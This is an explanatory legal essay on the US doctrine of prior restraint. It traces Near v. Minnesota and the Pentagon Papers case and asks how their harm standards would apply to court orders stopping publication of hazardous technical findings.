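# Prior restraint and the legal standard for stopping publication of hazardous findings

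## What a prior restraint is, and what Near v. Minnesota decided

In United States law, a prior restraint is an official order, or a system of official permission, that forbids speech before it takes place. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, even when the government may lawfully punish the speech after publication. A publisher can therefore have a constitutional right to print an article and still face prison or damages for printing it. The idea comes from the English dispute over the licensing of printing presses, and the Supreme Court brought it into modern American law in Near v. Minnesota (1931), a case about a Minneapolis scandal sheet. The same presumption now applies when someone asks a court to stop the publication of a hazardous finding, meaning a true technical result, such as a weapon design or a method of breaking into a common computer system, whose publication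 could help someone cause serious harm.

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Neither amendment mentions prior restraint. Judges developed the doctrine case by case, and scholars still disagree about its scope and whether it should exist.

### Prior restraint and its neighbours

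In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court defined prior restraints as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" issued before the communications are due to occur (quoted in Wells, 2000, *Bringing Structure to the Law of Injunctions Against Expression*). Bendor (1999), in *Prior Restraint, Incommensurability, and the Constitutionalism of Means*, describes two standard forms. Under a licensing scheme, a speaker needs an official's permission first, and speaking without it is a crime. Under an injunction, a judge orders a particular person not to speak and punishes disobedience as contempt of court.

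Bendor defines a prior restraint as a government body's action against a particular piece of speech, taken before or during publication in order to stop it. A criminal statute against publishing troop movements is not a prior restraint under this definition, however strongly it deters, because it is a general rule enforced only after someone has published. A prosecutor's letter warning an editor that charges will follow is not one either, because it is not legally binding. Officials can sometimes get much the same result by informally pressuring a distributor or an insurer, and Lakier (2026) traces the constitutional rule against such pressure from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) to *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

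Later punishment is a criminal penalty or damages award that a court imposes after publication. The threat of it may frighten a speaker into silence, as legislators often hope. But the speaker can still choose to publish, and the words then reach the public before any court rules on them.

A secrecy contract rests on consent. A person who joins an intelligence agency typically promises to submit later writings for official review, and courts have enforced that promise against former officers, sometimes by injunction. Oakes (1982), in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers*, cites the leading cases, known as Snepp, Marchetti and Colby. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a book whose author had skipped the review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.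 An order against such an author can look exactly like a prior restraint on a newspaper, but it enforces a promise the author made in exchange for access, and a newspaper that obtains the same material has made no such promise.

An author may also decide to withhold a result, or to publish it without the steps a reader would need to repeat it. Journals and companies often make such decisions. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a choice an author makes without official compulsion raises no constitutional question.

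### How an injunction works

An injunction is a court order to do something or not to do it. The party seeking one files a civil suit, and a judge decides without a jury. There are usually three stages. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, before any full hearing. Under the federal rules, an order granted without notice to the other side lasts at most fourteen days, with one extension of the same length for good cause. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing at which both sides appear, and it lasts until the court finally decides the case. A permanent injunction comes with the final judgment. Anyone who disobeys an order at any stage risks a fine or jail for contempt.

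Federal judges ordinarily weigh four factors when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, and the Supreme Court restated them in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party seeking the injunction must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money cannot later compensate for. The balance of hardships between the parties must favour the order, and the order must serve the public interest. For a permanent injunction, the party must have won the case, and the other factors are much the same.

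A temporary order works tolerably well in a dispute over a trademark or a felled tree, because somebody can pay for the harm if the order turns out to be a mistake. When the order forbids speech, the restriction is itself the constitutional injury, so courts have tightened the procedure. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down a ten-day order against a white supremacist rally because officials had obtained it without telling the organisers, whom they could easily have reached. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Court read its earlier rulings to mean that the government's burden does not shrink because a restraint is only temporary. A government lawyer is therefore not supposed to get a week's silence on weak evidence by promising to bring the proof later.

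The heavy presumption against prior restraints also differs from strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. This test applies to criminal statutes as well as injunctions and concerns the substance of the restriction, while the presumption concerns the means. A government with a good enough reason to punish a publication may still lack a good enough reason to stop it. Bendor cites Justice Byron White's 1971 remark that the government's failure to justify an injunction does not settle whether it could convict the publisher afterwards.

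It is unclear how much the presumption adds to strict scrutiny, and Wells compares two opinions that show the justices disagreeing. Antonin Scalia wrote in 1995 that every injunction restricting speech is literally a prior restraint and must meet a higher standard than ordinary rules on content do. Clarence Thomas assumed in 2000 that an injunction is a prior restraint only if it is based on content, and left uncertain whether such an injunction must then meet anything beyond strict scrutiny. The Court's majority had already moved toward Thomas's view in *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), where it upheld parts of an order keeping protesters away from an abortion clinic. The majority declined to treat the order as a prior restraint because it responded to earlier unlawful conduct and did not depend on what the protesters said. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* accordingly limits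 the category to injunctions based on content. An order against a technical article because of what readers could learn from it is clearly based on content, so the *Madsen* exception would not apply.

Courts almost always strike down a law once they classify it as a prior restraint, according to Scordato (1989), and Wells quotes Scordato's remark that the Supreme Court had never upheld one on pure speech. That record slightly overstates the rule's strength, because the Court has upheld some injunctions that affect expression. It upheld an order against sex-segregated job advertisements in a Pittsburgh newspaper and an order that kept the *Seattle Times* from publishing what it had learned through pretrial disclosure. In such cases, the Court has tended to explain briefly, or not at all, why the presumption against prior restraints did not apply.

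### The Saturday Press

The presumption starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In 1925 Minnesota had passed a law that treated any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory newspaper" as a public nuisance, the legal category that covers things like a foul-smelling factory on a residential street. The law applied to anyone who regularly produced, sold or gave away such a paper, and to anyone who owned a share in it. The county attorney could sue to close the paper. If the county attorney would not sue, the state attorney general could, and if neither would, any citizen of the county could. A judge could grant a temporary injunction on whatever evidence seemed sufficient and, after trial, ban the nuisance permanently. Anyone who disobeyed an injunction could be held in contempt and fined up to $1,000 or sent to the county jail for up to twelve months.

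As a defence, a publisher had to prove both that the charges were true and that he had printed them "with good motives and for justifiable ends". The state did not have to prove that any of the charges were false, and the court could infer malice from publication alone.

Jay Near and Howard Guilford, who had earlier run another Minneapolis scandal sheet, published nine issues of the *Saturday Press* between September and November 1927. The *Saturday Press* alleged that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling, bootlegging and racketeering in the city and that the authorities let him. It accused the police chief, Frank Brunskill, of taking graft, and the county attorney, Floyd Olson, of knowing and doing nothing. It was also viciously antisemitic throughout. Gunmen shot Guilford after the first issue. Brunskill stopped vendors from selling the paper as "inciting to riot", according to the Free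 Speech Center's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*, and Olson then went to court.

The injunction came in stages. On November 22, 1927, a judge ordered the defendants to explain why he should not issue a temporary injunction, and meanwhile barred them from publishing or even possessing the nine issues, any future issue, or anything similar under another name. At trial the state submitted only its complaint and the nine issues, and Near offered no evidence. The judge banned the paper permanently and forbade the defendants to publish "any publication whatsoever which is a malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper". Minnesota's supreme court, which had already upheld the law, affirmed, remarking that nothing in the judgment kept Near from running a newspaper "in harmony with the public welfare".

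Near's case reached the U.S. Supreme Court at a lucky time. Chief Justice William Howard Taft and Justice Edward Sanford had both died in March 1930, the month before the Court docketed it. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Near v. Minnesota*, the Taft court would probably have ruled against Near, and four of the remaining justices were certain to support the law. The two new justices, Charles Evans Hughes and Owen Roberts, joined Oliver Wendell Holmes, Louis Brandeis and Harlan Stone, and Near won 5–4 on June 1, 1931.

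### Hughes's reasoning

Hughes, the new Chief Justice, wrote for the majority. Minnesota called the proceeding the abatement of a nuisance, but Hughes judged it by its effect and concluded that it was "of the essence of censorship." Officials could bring a publisher before a judge, and unless the publisher proved that the charges he had printed were true and that his motives were good, the court would close the paper and treat any attempt to reopen it as contempt.

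Chief Justice Hughes used English history to show why censorship of this kind was special. Meyerson's *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine* describes a printer named Thomas Berthelet, whom a church court summoned in 1526 for printing a bishop's sermon before the bishop could review it. Nobody objected to the contents, which favoured burning heretical books. In 1538 Henry VIII required approval for all books, and a decree of 1586 allowed the printers' own guild, the Stationers Company, to search workshops and smash unlicensed presses. Parliament let the last licensing act lapse in 1694. William Blackstone, summarising English law in the 1760s, wrote that the liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". People could print what they pleased, but could be punished afterwards if it was unlawful.

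Hughes agreed with Blackstone that the chief purpose of press freedom is to prevent restraints before publication, but he did not accept that this was its only purpose. If it were, the government could let people print harmless things and then jail them for it, which is roughly how defenders of the Sedition Act of 1798 had used the distinction between prior restraint and later punishment. Hughes quoted earlier American authorities against so narrow a reading. He did not need to settle how far later punishment could go, because Minnesota's libel laws remained in force and any official whom Near had wronged could use them. He also pointed out that for about 150 years hardly anyone in the United States had tried to impose a prior restraint on criticism of officials.

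Minnesota argued that the law reached only the "business" of defamation, after repeated offences. Hughes answered that if Near had a right to print one issue, he had a right to print nine, because "he does not lose his right by exercising it." The law also let publishers defend themselves by proving truth and good motives to a judge. Hughes argued that a legislature able to require this could also make publishers prove it to an administrative officer, and could then decide for itself which ends were justifiable. He also rejected the argument that scandal might provoke violence, since a rule based on that danger would give control of the press to the readers most willing to riot. The majority struck down the law, as applied to Near, without considering whether anything he had printed was true.

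### The exceptions

Hughes conceded that the protection was "not absolutely unlimited" and named the exceptional cases. He wrote that a government at war could undoubtedly stop people from actually obstructing recruitment, and could stop newspapers from printing "the sailing dates of transports" or how many troops it had and where they were. Authorities might also enforce "the primary requirements of decency" against obscene publications, and protect the community against incitement to violence and to the forcible overthrow of the government. He left open what courts could do to protect private rights.

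None of this applied to the *Saturday Press*, so the paragraph is dictum, a remark that was not necessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. It has still been very influential. Meyerson (2001), in *Rewriting Near v. Minnesota*, rightly complains that Hughes never defined a prior restraint and listed his exceptions without explaining them. Hughes supported the wartime examples only by citing a law professor's book.

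Hughes's example of sailing dates is the relevant one for hazardous findings. Publishing a sailing date does harm because the date is true, the enemy does not yet have it, and a submarine captain can act on it within days, whereas obscenity offends people and incitement persuades them. Readers can argue about the war almost as well without knowing the date. Because a troopship is such an easy case, Hughes could give the example without saying how probable the sinking had to be, whether a government could invoke the example in peacetime, or whether it covered information that helps someone cause harm only after months of further work.

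### Butler's dissent

Pierce Butler, a Minnesotan, wrote for the four dissenters. His best argument was that Minnesota had no licenser of the kind Blackstone had objected to, an official who read manuscripts and decided alone what the public might see. Under the Minnesota law, a court acted after publication, on evidence, and forbade a proven wrongdoer to continue the wrong. In Butler's view that was not a previous restraint "within the proper meaning of that phrase". He added that the majority seemed to allow injunctions against obscene periodicals under a neighbouring clause of the same law, and he could see no constitutional difference between the two clauses. He also argued that libel suits were no use against an "insolvent publisher" inclined to blackmail. He based the concern about blackmail on the record, in which Near himself had said that a former partner used their earlier paper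 for that purpose.

Butler was right about Blackstone. Wells, like most later scholars, agrees that the term first referred to licensing, and Benno Schmidt, in the encyclopedia entry *Prior Restraint and Censorship*, notes that injunctions lack many of the faults of licensing. Unlike a judge, who sees only the disputes that someone brings, a licenser reads everything and has a professional stake in finding something to suppress.

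Hughes still had the stronger argument about Minnesota's law, because the order forbade issues that Near had not yet written. To learn whether a new issue was acceptable, Near had to either ask the judge, who would then be acting as a licenser, or publish and risk jail. This reasoning applies less well when a judge has read a finished article and forbids only that article. Courts have extended *Near* to such orders anyway, mostly without examining the difference.

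The question did not return to the Supreme Court for decades, until *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), when the justices allowed a neighbourhood group to hand out leaflets about a real-estate broker's practices. The Court by then spoke of a "heavy presumption" against prior restraints, a phrase it had coined in *Bantam Books*. A few weeks after *Keefe*, it applied the presumption to the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

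### Is a ban in advance really worse?

Alexander Bickel, the Yale professor who argued for the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case, defended the distinction by saying that the threat of punishment chills speech, while a prior restraint freezes it. Duncan (2008) credits the contrast to Bickel. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted it in *Nebraska Press*, when it threw out an order that kept journalists from reporting a murder suspect's confessions.

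Criminal penalties and injunctions against publication differ in timing. A criminal penalty takes full effect only after a charge, a trial and the last appeal, and the public can read the article throughout. An injunction takes effect when the judge signs it, and if an appeals court later overturns it, the story may no longer be worth running. The procedure differs too, because a criminal defendant can insist on a jury and on proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a single judge decides on an injunction. Amar (2007), in *The California Supreme Court Decides an Important "Prior Restraint" Case*, thinks courts overlook this difference in procedure.

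A judge who rules before publication must also guess what harm it will do, while a court that rules afterward can look at what happened. The Nebraska trial judge had found only that publicity *could* damage the suspect's right to a fair trial. Chief Justice Warren Burger called that conclusion speculative because it dealt with "factors unknown and unknowable", and noted that in a town of 850 people rumour would spread whatever the newspapers did.

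In a 1981 article, Vincent Blasi tried to explain what licensing and injunctions have in common, since the Court had mostly just asserted the similarity. He argued, among other things, that if courts regularly issued injunctions against speech, the public would come to see published speech as approved by the state, and even permitted criticism would lose some of its force. Bendor rejects this argument, drawing on Martin Redish, another critic of the doctrine. Redish replied that if courts applied the same protective standards to injunctions as to prosecutions, publication would not imply official approval. Redish seems right about a legal system in which injunctions are rare, but Blasi's worry is more plausible where officials routinely review everything in a field.

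### The collateral bar rule

The most concrete difference between an injunction and a criminal statute is that a person who disobeys an injunction usually cannot argue in defense that it was unconstitutional, while a person who breaks a statute can, and goes free if the argument succeeds. Lawyers call this limit on challenging injunctions the collateral bar rule, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967).

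In 1963, Birmingham, Alabama, required a permit for parades, and the city commission could refuse one on grounds as loose as "good order, morals or convenience". According to the Free Speech Center, the police commissioner told a civil rights group associated with Martin Luther King Jr. that it would never get a permit. The city then got an injunction from a state judge, who did not hear from the marchers first. They marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced their leaders to five days in jail for contempt. The Supreme Court upheld the sentences five to four. It held that the leaders could not challenge the order's constitutionality at the contempt trial because they had deliberately disobeyed it without first asking a court to lift or narrow it.

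One of those leaders, Fred Shuttlesworth, was also convicted under the permit ordinance itself for the Good Friday march. The Supreme Court reversed that conviction in 1969 because the ordinance gave officials far too much discretion. His conviction for violating the injunction during the same march still stood, even though the injunction relied on the same unconstitutional permit requirement.

A publisher under an injunction is in a similar position. If it publishes at once, it will probably be punished even if the order was unlawful, so the safe course is to stay silent and appeal. *Walker* left room for exceptions when an order is "transparently invalid" or when people face delay in trying to challenge it, and Bendor considers it uncertain how far the rule applies to restraints on pure speech. In the 1980s a federal appeals court excused a Providence newspaper that had defied a transparently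 invalid order, but told publishers in future to seek an emergency appeal first if they could.

According to Bendor, Owen Fiss thought the only problem with injunctions against publication was the collateral bar rule, which prevents defendants from challenging an injunction's constitutionality in contempt proceedings. Without that rule, Fiss saw no reason to deny courts the power to issue such injunctions. Bendor doubts that one procedural rule matters so much, and cites the *New York Times* as evidence. In 1971 the paper was willing to risk prosecution under the Espionage Act, but it stopped publishing the Pentagon Papers when a judge ordered it to, while insisting that the order was unconstitutional. An injunction names its addressee and makes punishment close to certain, and many people who would defy a prosecutor will not defy a court. The example is only one newspaper, and an establishment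 one, but it fits the claim that a prior restraint "freezes" speech.

### Jeffries and his critics

John Calvin Jeffries Jr., a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in 1983 that the doctrine had outlived its purpose. He said a rule against licensing had become a rule of special hostility to injunctions, and the Supreme Court had never properly explained why. In a passage that Meyerson quotes, Jeffries concluded that prior restraint "no longer warrants use as an independent category of First Amendment analysis". On this view, courts should focus on which speech the Constitution protects. The government may neither ban nor punish a protected article, but when an article is unprotected, a narrow order against it may do less damage than a vague criminal statute that worries editors across the country.

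Mayton (1982) took the point further in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, arguing that the preference for later punishment burdens speech in ways that nobody had properly counted. Scordato also made a rough comparison of the two threats. An injunction strongly threatens one person or a few, while a statute threatens everyone less strongly but may silence more speech in total. Courts do not treat that weaker threat as trivial. *Chill* (2026) finds concern about self-censorship in almost every area of free speech law, so it is odd to say that statutes *merely* chill speech.

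Jeffries's argument is strongest for national secrets. In a passage that Duncan quotes, he observed that nearly all the harm from revealing a state secret comes from the first publication. Prosecuting the publisher afterwards does not take the secret back from a foreign army. The threat of prosecution may prevent the disclosure, but as Bendor points out, it will not stop a speaker who accepts the consequences or who wrongly believes that the Constitution protects the publication. In *Nebraska Press* the Court described a prior restraint as an "immediate and irreversible sanction". That is true of news but much less true of a weapon design, which will work just as well if a judge lifts the order a year later. Once the design is published, nobody can recall the copies. Delay is harmful, however, when the finding would also have warned people who could repair a flaw.

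Meyerson replies that even the critics accept that the government may punish some speech. The line between protected and unprotected speech will therefore be unclear, officials will push against it, and procedure has to provide some of the protection. Meyerson adds that Scordato's comparison is mathematically unresolvable because nobody can measure either threat. Forced to choose, Meyerson prefers the protection with centuries of history behind it. Emerson (1955) had earlier given a more practical defence in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, arguing that a rule about the form of a restriction spares judges some of the balancing that other free speech tests require. Judges then have less need to set their own views on politics or economics against the legislature's.

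Meyerson's argument about procedure seems to overcome the objection when the speech is news or political criticism, because wrongly blocking such speech greatly harms the public, while people can usually respond to something that should not have been published. The argument is weaker for secrets, because nobody can undo their publication.

Some of the critics stop short of Jeffries's conclusion. Redish objected mainly to orders that a judge issues before a full hearing, and would have treated an injunction after a complete trial more like any other restriction. Bendor similarly regards delay as the only serious constitutional obstacle to injunctions, and would allow far more of them than American courts do. This distinction is awkward for hazardous findings, because a government that learns of an article days before publication most needs a temporary restraining order, which a judge must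 grant or refuse on the least evidence. Without that order, the article will be out before any trial begins.

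## New York Times v. United States and where the harm test comes from

In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked for an emergency order of this kind against the New York Times, which had already printed the first articles of a series. *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), usually called the Pentagon Papers case, ended the dispute seventeen days after the first article appeared. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. The Court issued a short unsigned opinion, and all nine justices also wrote separately. The sentence that later became known as the legal test comes from one of those separate opinions, which only two justices supported.

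### Seventeen days in June

The Pentagon Papers were a 47-volume history of American involvement in Vietnam. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned the study, and a Pentagon task force wrote it between 1967 and 1969. The Defense Department made only fifteen copies and classified the study "Top Secret—Sensitive", according to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019). Daniel Ellsberg, who had written part of the history and then turned against the war, photocopied it and gave the copy to a *Times* reporter in March 1971. The *Times* studied it in secret for about three months and published the first article on Sunday, June 13. The series suggested that President Lyndon Johnson's administration had repeatedly misled the public about its plans for the war.

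The Justice Department sued on Monday. On Tuesday, Judge Murray Gurfein, whom Nixon had appointed a month earlier, granted a temporary restraining order in *United States v. New York Times Company* (1971), which the government had filed in the federal trial court in Manhattan. He wrote that he was expressing no opinion on the merits and that the government had sued in good faith. He balanced the harms, as courts ordinarily do in injunction cases, and reasoned that a few days' silence would harm the newspaper less than publication might harm the country. The order was to expire at one o'clock on Saturday.

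By Friday, June 18, the *Washington Post* had its own copy and was printing from it, so the government sued in Washington too. Judge Gerhard Gesell refused even a temporary order. He had received no precise information about any injury, and he thought criminal prosecution was the only remedy the Constitution or Congress had provided. A panel of the appeals court reversed him the next day, two to one. The majority did not see how a judge could know the documents were harmless history without a hearing and at least a quick look at them. J. Skelly Wright, dissenting, objected that officials had produced only a "top secret" label and two affidavits with no facts in them.

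Both trial judges then heard evidence and refused a preliminary injunction. Gurfein ruled on June 19 that the government had given "no cogent reasons" why the documents would vitally affect national security, apart from embarrassment, but he kept the restraint in place for the appeal. Gesell, under a deadline from the appeals court, began his hearing at 8 a.m. on June 21 and ruled shortly before 5 p.m.

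On June 23 the two federal appeals courts, sitting with their full benches, reached different results. The Washington court upheld Gesell, seven to two. In *United States v. New York Times Company* (1971), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit voted five to three to send the *Times* case back to Gurfein for closed hearings, which he was to finish by July 3. He had to decide whether any item in the Special Appendix, a list the government had filed, posed "such grave and immediate danger to the security of the United States" that a court should forbid its publication.

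Those hearings never took place. The *Times* petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court on the morning of June 24. On June 25 the Court agreed to hear the case, set argument for 11 a.m. the next day and excused the parties from printing their briefs. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the trial record in the *Times* case reached the Court at seven or eight on the evening of June 25, and the briefs less than two hours before the argument. The Court ruled on June 30.

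Kobrick points out that none of the five federal courts involved found a preliminary injunction justified. The government still halted the *Times* series for fifteen days, because each court wanted time to consider the question or to let a higher court consider it.

### What the unsigned opinion left out

The Court's own opinion is less than a page long. It quotes the "heavy presumption" from *Bantam Books* and the "heavy burden of showing justification" from *Keefe*, and agrees with Gurfein, Gesell and the Washington appeals court that the government had not met that burden. It does not specify what kind of harm would have been enough, how likely or imminent that harm had to be, or whether an act of Congress would have made a difference.

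Readers tend to fill the gap from the separate opinions. Kobrick, for example, says the Court held that the government had failed to show irreparable harm to national security. That fairly describes what several justices thought, but the phrase "irreparable harm" does not appear in the opinion they issued together.

### The standard the government wanted

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold argued for the government, relying mainly on the President's inherent powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces, which come from the Constitution and not from Congress. In the lower courts, the Justice Department had also relied on a section of the Espionage Act that punishes anyone who "communicates" defence information to people not entitled to it. Gurfein had rejected that argument because the section does not mention publishing, although neighbouring sections do.

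The government asked the Court to allow an injunction whenever publication threatened "grave and irreparable" injury to the public interest. Its lawyers conceded that the harm might not follow immediately, and argued that they had to prove only "a real likelihood" of it, not that it was inevitable. But the same brief also used the Second Circuit's phrase, "grave and immediate danger", in a passage that Justice Thurgood Marshall quoted.

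Justice Byron White gave the fullest answer to the proposal. He noted that it would allow an injunction whether or not the material was classified, whether or not a criminal statute forbade its publication, and however the newspaper had obtained it. He did not accept that the President and the courts had such broad inherent power, at least until Congress had investigated and legislated.

White also thought that the standard would give later courts little guidance. If the government won, the documents would stay sealed, the Court's opinion could not describe them, and the newspapers could not print them. A judge in the next case would know that some documents had posed a "grave" enough danger, but could not compare them with the documents at hand. White was reluctant to have courts start blocking publication under this standard without direction from Congress.

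Justice White admitted that it was "not easy" to turn down officials who predicted serious damage in good faith. He was reassured that such cases would be rare, since a newspaper normally publishes before the government knows enough to sue. In this case, some of the damage had already happened, many unauthorised people had the documents, and an order against two newspapers might not have prevented the rest.

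White's objection about sealed evidence is a good one, but it applies to any standard a court uses on secret material, including the stricter one he supported. A stricter standard makes such injunctions rarer, but the first one granted would be just as hard for a later judge to understand.

### The other votes for the newspapers

Hugo Black and William O. Douglas would have allowed no injunctions against the press. Black thought the Court should have ended the restraints without hearing argument, and that every further moment of them violated the First Amendment. At the hearing, Griswold had told him it was obvious that "'no law' does not mean 'no law'", since the Constitution also gives the executive responsibilities. Black replied in his opinion that the First Amendment came after the original Constitution's grants of power and was meant to limit them. He called "security" a "broad, vague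 generality" that should not override it. Douglas agreed, and added that nothing in the material the government had singled out was more recent than 1968 and that it was "all history, not future events". He left open what Congress's war powers might allow, because Congress had not declared war on North Vietnam.

William Brennan accepted that previous decisions had recognised an exception for a "single, extremely narrow class of cases", and only in wartime. He turned Hughes's troopship example from *Near* into a standard of proof. The government had to allege and prove that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event "kindred to imperiling the safety of a transport already at sea". Its lawyers had said throughout that publication "could", "might" or "may" prejudice the national interest. Brennan considered this conjecture, which could never support a restraint.

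Brennan also considered whether the exception could apply in peacetime. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the power of modern weapons might justify suppressing information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust", but noted that the government had not even alleged that publishing the Vietnam history would cause anything of that nature. The remark did not decide the question, but it suggests that a large enough harm might take the place of a state of war. It does not suggest that such a harm would remove the need for certainty, since Brennan then demanded proof that the event must inevitably follow.

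Brennan applied the same standard to temporary orders. He wrote that every restraint in the case had been unconstitutional, including those that judges had issued only to gain time to examine the government's claim. This is the hardest part of his opinion to follow in practice because, as the Washington panel reasonably said, a judge cannot tell whether a document is dangerous without reading it. Under Brennan's rule, a government with a real emergency must bring its proof to court within hours, or the article will appear. The opposite rule would let an official stop publication by asserting an emergency and prove it later, which is roughly what happened to the *Times*.

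Potter Stewart wrote the opinion that contains the harm test, and White joined it. Most of it concerns the division of power. Stewart reasoned that because the President has largely unchecked power over defence and foreign affairs, the President also has the main duty to keep the necessary secrets, through executive regulations and a sensible classification system. He warned that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people will stop respecting classification. Congress could help by passing criminal laws, which courts would apply. But the administration had asked the Court to stop two newspapers from printing material because the executive insisted that this was in the national interest, without asking it to apply a law or regulation.

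Stewart was convinced that the executive branch was right that some of the documents should not be published. But he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. He therefore concluded that the First Amendment did not allow the Court to block publication.

Stewart cited no authority for the formula, though most of its words were already in use. "Irreparable" is the standard term in injunction law, and the *Times*'s lawyers had told Gurfein that the government must prove "grave and irreparable" harm. "Immediate" appears in the Second Circuit's order and in Gesell's ruling, and "direct" has a counterpart in Brennan's opinion. "Surely" most clearly separates the formula from the government's proposal, because Griswold had asked for an injunction based on a real likelihood of harm. Stewart also left out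 "grave", so the formula doesn't specify how large the damage must be.

Logically, the sentence states only when a court must refuse an injunction. Stewart did not write that a court must, or even may, grant one once the government proves damage of this kind. He and White also left open whether the standard would be lower if Congress had authorised such suits.

Thurgood Marshall asked whether the courts or Congress had the power to make law, and did not reach the question of harm. He allowed that the President's powers might support a suit to stop publication in some situations, but said a court could not use its contempt power to prevent conduct that Congress had specifically declined to prohibit. By his count, Congress had done so at least twice. In 1917, after declaring war on Germany, it rejected a proposal to let the President ban the publication of useful defence information by proclamation.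 In 1957 a government commission proposed making it a crime to wilfully disclose secret information without authorisation, and that proposal also failed. Marshall concluded that the government could use a criminal statute if one already covered the newspapers, and that if none did, it was because Congress had refused to pass one.

### The dissents

Harlan, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun objected most strongly to the pace of the case. Burger complained that no judge knew all the facts, and that lawyers for both sides had often been unable to answer factual questions at the hearing. He blamed the *Times*, which had spent months on its own analysis and then treated any further delay as intolerable. He would have let Gurfein finish his hearings without a fixed deadline, and kept the *Post* under restraint in the meantime. He also noted that the *Times* had copyrighted its articles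 and seemed ready to seek injunctions against anyone who copied them. Brennan rejected the comparison with copyright because copyright protects only a form of words, whereas the government was trying to suppress the ideas in the documents.

Harlan listed seven questions that the Court should have considered, including whether the breach of secrecy was harmful in itself, whatever the documents contained. Forced to decide, he would have given judges a very limited role. A court should satisfy itself that the subject fell within the President's foreign relations power. It could also insist that the head of the department concerned, such as the Secretary of State, personally consider the matter and conclude that disclosure would "irreparably impair the national security". Harlan thought judges should not then assess the likely damage themselves, because such predictions were political and judges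 had neither the skill nor the responsibility to make them.

Blackmun joined Harlan but wanted courts to weigh the "broad right of the press to print" against the "very narrow right of the Government to prevent", using standards that nobody had yet developed. He had looked briefly at the documents and feared that a dissenting appeals judge, Malcolm Wilkey, might be right to predict the deaths of soldiers and the destruction of alliances. If such things happened, Blackmun wrote, the public would know who was responsible.

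The dissenters' complaint about haste is largely fair, but it is a weaker argument for an injunction than they believed, because judges are supposed to rely on the heavy presumption against prior restraints when they do not know enough. Harlan's rule is more seriously flawed because, in national security cases, it would replace that presumption with a check on whether the right official had signed the right statement, and the official would usually belong to the administration that the article embarrassed.

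### How two votes became the test

The separate opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court give the following count.

| Proposition | Justices | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not justified an injunction | Black, Douglas, Brennan, Stewart, White, Marshall | 6 |
| Courts may not stop the press from publishing news | Black, Douglas | 2 |
| The government must prove an inevitable, direct and immediate event like the loss of a transport at sea | Brennan | 1 |
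| There can be no injunction unless disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Stewart, White | 2 |
| The lack of authority from Congress counted against the injunction, whatever the First Amendment might allow with it | Stewart, White, Marshall | 3 |
| Even the temporary orders were unconstitutional | Black, Douglas, Brennan | 3 |
| Judges should largely accept the executive's view of the harm | Burger, Harlan, Blackmun | 3 |

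Seven justices, all except Black and Douglas, thought an injunction against a newspaper might sometimes be constitutional, but no five agreed on when.

Stewart's formula gained its standing partly because he and White held the deciding votes. Black and Douglas would have refused every injunction. Brennan would have refused any that fell short of Stewart's formula, because he required the same certainty, directness and immediacy, and also a particular kind of event. Those three, Stewart and White made a majority of five, so a government that had no statute and could not meet the formula would have lost on the 1971 Court, whatever Marshall and the three dissenters thought. To win, the government needed two votes besides the dissenters'. Even if an act of Congress had satisfied Marshall, the other vote would almost certainly have had to come from Stewart or White.

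The Supreme Court later held in *Marks v. United States* (1977) that when no single explanation has majority support, the holding is the position of the justices who agreed with the result on the narrowest grounds. Stewart's formula is a natural candidate because it rules out fewer injunctions than Brennan's standard or Black's absolute rule, but the lack of a statute is arguably a narrower ground still, and three justices relied on it. Lawyers probably prefer the formula partly because a judge can quote it in one line and compare it with the evidence, whereas the unsigned opinion contains no test to apply.

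Courts have not always used this formula. In *S.E.C. v. Lowe*, a later case about an investment adviser's newsletters, the court described the exceptional case as one involving a "threat of a grave and immediate danger to the security of the United States". It took those words from the Second Circuit's *United States v. New York Times Company* (1971), the decision the Supreme Court had reversed, and also cited Brennan's opinion. The wording can matter because a grave and immediate danger may not be certain to cause damage.

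### The documents that failed it

The formula is short, and the opinions do not discuss the documents individually, so the best guide to its strictness is the evidence that failed to meet it. Alongside its public brief, the government filed a sealed one that identified the items it considered most dangerous. The sealed brief has eleven numbered items, and Kobrick reprints several of them. Law professor John Cary Sims later studied this evidence in *Triangulating the Boundaries of Pentagon Papers* (1993).

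The government's first argument concerned diplomacy. Four volumes covered attempts to negotiate an end to the war through intermediaries, including the Canadian, Polish, Italian, Romanian and Norwegian governments. Similar talks were still going on. The volumes contained rude remarks about some of the people involved, and the government argued that publication was "likely to close up channels of communication" that might help end the fighting.

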